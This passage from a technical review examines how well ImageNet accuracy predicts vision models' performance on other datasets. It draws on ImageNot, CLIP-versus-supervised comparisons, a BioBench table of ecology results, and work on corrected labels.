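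For five of the six practical datasets, the networks' average score on the other five tasks predicted their performance better than ImageNet accuracy did, though only slightly better for proteins and skin cancer. For the camera traps, the rank correlation with performance (which compares only the order of the networks) was 0.93 for that average and 0.58 for ImageNet accuracy.

### The same designs on a different dataset

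In transfer experiments, every network has already learned from ImageNet's images and labels. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) removed that influence by training network designs from scratch on 1,000 classes that don't appear in ImageNet. They chose 1,000 web images for each class by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels.

The ImageNot study compared nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, and found that they ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. Each design's accuracy relative to AlexNet's was also nearly the same on the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01. The best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

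This is strong evidence that the main advances in network design were not specific to ImageNet. The networks trained on ImageNot were never trained on ImageNet's labels, so bias in those labels can't have raised their ImageNot scores. However, a design that is good at learning one dataset's quirks may also be good at learning another's.

The matching order is much weaker evidence about comparisons between models with similar accuracy. The nine designs are milestones spread over 28 points, so most of the order was easy to reproduce. When the team altered the test images, for example by blurring or cropping them, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNetV2 at the top on both datasets. When they repeated training on the smaller CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best designs overlapped in some settings. They list comparisons between models of similar ability as a limitation.

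Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, sampled 500 designs from one broad family of convolutional networks and trained them on ImageNet and eight other datasets. On some of these datasets, designs with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do worse. Using ImageNet subsets with fewer classes considerably raised the correlations with accuracy on the other datasets, which suggests that the best design depends partly on how many classes it must tell apart. ImageNot has as many classes as ImageNet and nearly as many images, which may be one reason designs ranked so similarly on the two.

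### Models that tie on ImageNet

Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy can perform differently on other datasets. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared a supervised vision transformer with a supervised ConvNeXt, both of which scored 85.5% on ImageNet. Across 19 other datasets, a simple classifier averaged 67.8% with the transformer's features and 71.0% with ConvNeXt's.

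They also tested two CLIP models, which scored only 66% to 67% on ImageNet but averaged 72.2% on the other datasets, more than either supervised model. The 18-point deficit on ImageNet is misleading because the CLIP models classified its images using only the class names, while the supervised models had trained on its labels. The best original CLIP model scores 76.2% on ImageNet using only class names, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, but 83.9% when a simple classifier on its features trains on ImageNet's labels, according to Stevens (2025) in *BioBench*. Whether two models tie on ImageNet can therefore depend on which method the researchers used.

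Stevens used the second method for all 46 models in a comparison on nine ecology tasks, which makes their ImageNet scores easier to compare. These are the best general-purpose models from five families, along with BioCLIP 2, which specialises in biology. The ecology scores give rare classes as much weight as common ones:

| Model | Training | ImageNet | Average of nine tasks | Pressed plants | Mammal behaviour |
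|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 65.2 | 73.9 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 87.8 | 42.0 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 86.7 | 41.7 | 64.3 | 57.1 |
| AIMv2 | Images and text | 86.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 68.8 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 83.9 | 36.7 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| BioCLIP 2 | Biological images and text | 80.0 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 46.4 |

DINOv2 and AIMv2 tie on ImageNet, but DINOv2 is 16 points better at identifying pressed plants and AIMv2 is almost 12 points better at recognising what mammals are doing. Still, the average scores of the five general-purpose models across the nine tasks are consistent with their ImageNet ranking. BioCLIP 2 is an exception, presumably because it trained on the kind of image that these tasks use.

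Across all 46 models, ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in ecology scores, and the rank correlation was 0.55. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation was 0.42, with a wide 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.65. Another passage in the paper gives these two correlations as 0.82 and 0.55. Stevens estimates that choosing between two of these stronger models by ImageNet accuracy gives the wrong one about 30% of the time. The formula he used is exact only for a different kind of rank correlation. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.42 implies about 36%.

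Models trained without labels can also match supervised ones on other tasks despite a slightly lower ImageNet score. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, reports that a large SimCLR network and a supervised network of the same design had no clear winner over 12 datasets, although the supervised one was 1.8 points better on ImageNet. With a smaller network, the supervised version had a larger ImageNet lead of 6.8 points, and it was also better on all 12 datasets with unchanged features and on 10 of the 12 after fine-tuning.

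Models with equal accuracy can also fail in different ways. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 models, including a supervised ResNet-50 and a CLIP model that both score 76% on ImageNet. On sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renditions of familiar objects, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to about half its normal level, while CLIP's was slightly above normal (some of these test sets are easier because they have fewer classes). But CLIP's confidence was a much worse guide to whether its answer was right, with a calibration error five times as large as ResNet-50's.

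*LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose a vision-language model for a new task, points out that ImageNet accuracy gives the same ranking of models for every task, while the actual ranking changes from one dataset to another.

### Whether corrected labels would predict better

None of the studies cited here tests whether multi-label accuracy predicts transfer better than top-1 accuracy. Vishniakov and colleagues measured both ReaL accuracy and transfer but didn't relate the two, and their four main models would have been too few for a useful answer.

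Such a test would show whether correcting the labels makes ImageNet more useful for choosing a model. Beyer and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the original labels might soon stop being useful for evaluation, but they based this on how people judged the models' answers to ImageNet images, not on the models' performance on other tasks.

ImageNet single-label accuracy and scores on ReImageNet's labels rank most older supervised models in nearly the same order, so they would give nearly the same predictions of how those models perform on other tasks. Pairs of models that change order are more informative. For example, SigLIP2 moves ahead of EfficientNetV2 on ReImageNet's labels. If SigLIP2 also did better on new tasks, that would fit the corrected ranking, but it could also be because SigLIP2 trained on a much wider range of images. A convincing test would need many such pairs, including some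 in which both models trained on similar data.
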